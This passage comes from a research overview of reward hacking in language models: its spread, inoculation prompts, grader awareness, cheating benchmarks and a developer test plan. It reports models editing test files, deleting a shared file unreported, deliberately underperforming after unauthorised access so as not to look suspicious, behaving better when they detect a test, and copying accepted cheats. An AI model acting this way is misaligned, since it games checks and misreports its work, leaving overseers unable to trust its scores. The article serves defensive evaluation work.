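Comparisons between checkpoints are more trustworthy than the size of any one gap, because a flaw in the documents would affect every checkpoint. The rise could also have come from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, but the researchers examined both possibilities and found that neither explained it.

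### How reward hacking spreads

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks with a loophole, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the trained version. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training had apparently taught the models to follow the grader more generally, as well as to edit test files.

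How far learned hacking spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, in which the gpt-oss models transferred a tendency to hack to new coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. The jump from 33 to 86 points may therefore be close to the high end across models.

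*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) showed that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misbehave outside programming, on prompts quite unlike those it trained on. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to such training teaching the model to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task.

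*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four environments with built-in loopholes and found more limited transfer to other settings. The models learned, for instance, to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to alter an exposed score. Ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved while a model was learning these habits, so a developer watching those scores would have had no warning.

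In the same experiments, exploits passed from a capable teacher model to student models through supervised fine-tuning. This is a concern for recent recipes that train several specialists and merge them into one final model, because a single specialist that learned to hack could pass its exploits to the final model. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning persisted longer than those learned from a teacher.

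### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

If the spread comes from a conflict between what the developers want and what they reward, removing the conflict should reduce it. The most direct way is to fix the check. Another is to tell the model during training that the hack is permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that edits a test file is then rewarded for something its instructions allow, so it no longer learns to go against its developers to get reward.

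MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, have studied permission prompts, which tell the model during training that it may exploit the loophole. According to Højmark and colleagues, this works in part. It reduces the wider misbehaviour, but the model can still generalise badly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) warns that common remedies of this kind can hide the misbehaviour, so that it appears only when the prompt contains particular triggers. A developer who uses a permission prompt therefore needs to test the model without it, and in settings that resemble the original training tasks. The prompt also leaves the loophole open, so the reward still favours the hack over an honest attempt.

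Using preference training afterwards to repair the model has a similar weakness. It rewards good conduct on the prompts the developer included, and a reward-seeker can learn from this which situations reward good conduct. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), by many of the same researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, provides some evidence for this. Its alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during that training. It seems safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the hacking began than to try to remove the hacking with more training.

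### Models that reason about their own training

Models sometimes take the grader into account even without planted beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the project, describes a late o3 checkpoint that was supposed to give the user a random odd number. A stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

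A model's written reasoning does not always show that it is aware of the grader. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for environments that are easy and hard to exploit, and the difference grew over training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model had been using that representation to earn reward. These findings concern awareness, and a model can be aware of a grader without putting what the grader rewards ahead of the task.

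A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes cases in which a model may correctly recognise an alignment test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. By the end of o3's capabilities training, this kind of reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

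Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also want the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model with bad goals could then protect them by earning high rewards for good behaviour, so that training has nothing to correct. The reward would then be least informative about the model the developer most needs to catch.

### What falling cheating rates show

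The latest models cheat much less on at least one public test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

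In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*. Google's models cheated more often, at 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. As recently as June, the evaluation group METR had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

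Even a 0.8% cheating rate is high for an agent that does many tasks a day. If runs are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

A bigger problem is that a reward-seeker would also do well on a test it recognises. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, done in a couple of days, that used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

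Fable 5.2 may take the line as a sign that someone is grading its honesty, or just as a reminder of what people want. Part of the improvement looks genuine, because Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line. But some of the cheating nearly escaped notice. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct accusations for bugs, a small example of the misled evaluators described earlier.

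Anthropic's own figures also suggest that its models are becoming more sensitive to tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a judge searched audit transcripts for cases in which a model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a decision it then made. The judge found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a developer would need to know to correct the other scores.

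Results from cybersecurity tests are worse, though they mostly cover slightly older models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of all passes came from cheating, so the honest pass rate was only 26.1%. Stern instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they increased it for four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

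The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of training matter a lot, which is encouraging for developers, who control them.

AISI also found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked, and often wrote no reasoning about it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), however, cites a study in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Reading a model's reasoning will thus catch many cases but can't establish that the model isn't reward hacking.

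Tests of single agents may miss cheating that appears in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, with no record of teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

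Only some of this looks like learning what the grader accepts. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which a pure reward-seeker would have no reason to do, so imitation must explain part of the effect.

The newest models behave better on tests, and at least some of that improvement is probably real. But we can't tell from the falling rates of misbehavior whether the models follow the task more closely or have become better at detecting what a test rewards. Planting opposite beliefs in the models could help distinguish these explanations, but Højmark and colleagues published results only for o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5.

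### A test plan for a trained model

A developer should run these tests on the reference policy, several checkpoints, and the final model. Otherwise the developer can't tell what the latest round of training changed.

1. **Give the model tasks with known loopholes, including some it can't solve honestly.** Have an AI monitor flag suspicious runs and people read a sample of all runs, including unflagged ones. Report honest successes separately from passes. Don't count on the model's own account of what it did.
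2. **Repeat the tasks with and without a line saying that they are a test.** About 35 runs per condition are enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 34% to 7%, with 80% power at the 5% level. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430.
3. **Check how realistic the tests are.** Anthropic notes that artificial audits often contain details that give them away to a capable model. It compares test transcripts with transcripts of real use to see how often the test looks like the more realistic of the pair.
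4. **Plant opposite beliefs about the grader.** The honesty version needs only two fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Add two more copies in which users and the developer disagree, as a control. Also run the method on a model deliberately trained to please the grader, because a small gap means little unless the method can find a large one.
5. **Look for other misbehaviour if any hacking turns up.** Include long agent tasks, such as ones that tempt the model to falsify a report or disable monitoring, as well as chat.
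6. **Put the model in a team whose record contains an accepted cheat**, then give it a new task with an empty record.

The developer shouldn't train on these results, just as it shouldn't train on the verdicts of held-out judges, because the tests would then become another grader for the model to satisfy. The table shows what each result implies for each part of the method.

| Result | Reward | Reference policy and KL penalty | Constraints |
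|---|---|---|---|
| The model exploits loopholes, but its grader gap is no larger than the reference policy's | Close the loopholes, since the model has probably learned a narrow trick | Restart from a checkpoint that doesn't use the trick | Limit tampering with tests and records over whole tasks, and detect it with a program |
| The grader gap grows during training | Find the prompts on which the reward conflicts with the intention, and fix them before training further | Don't make the late checkpoint the new reference policy or use it to teach other models | Restrict what the model can access, because it may satisfy a learned cost only while that cost applies |
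| Cheating falls when the prompt mentions a test | Treat high scores on recognisable tests as weak evidence, and add more realistic tasks | Measure the KL divergence on ordinary requests as well as test prompts | Check the limits against records of real use |
| Hacking appears together with unrelated misbehaviour | Fix the check, and use a permission prompt only as a stopgap | Return to a checkpoint from before the hacking | Test every category of harm again, on agent tasks as well as chat |
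| Cheating is rare, the gap is small, and the method found a large gap in the model trained to please the grader | Keep the reward for this kind of task | Keep the current setting | Keep the limits, and repeat the tests after the next training run |
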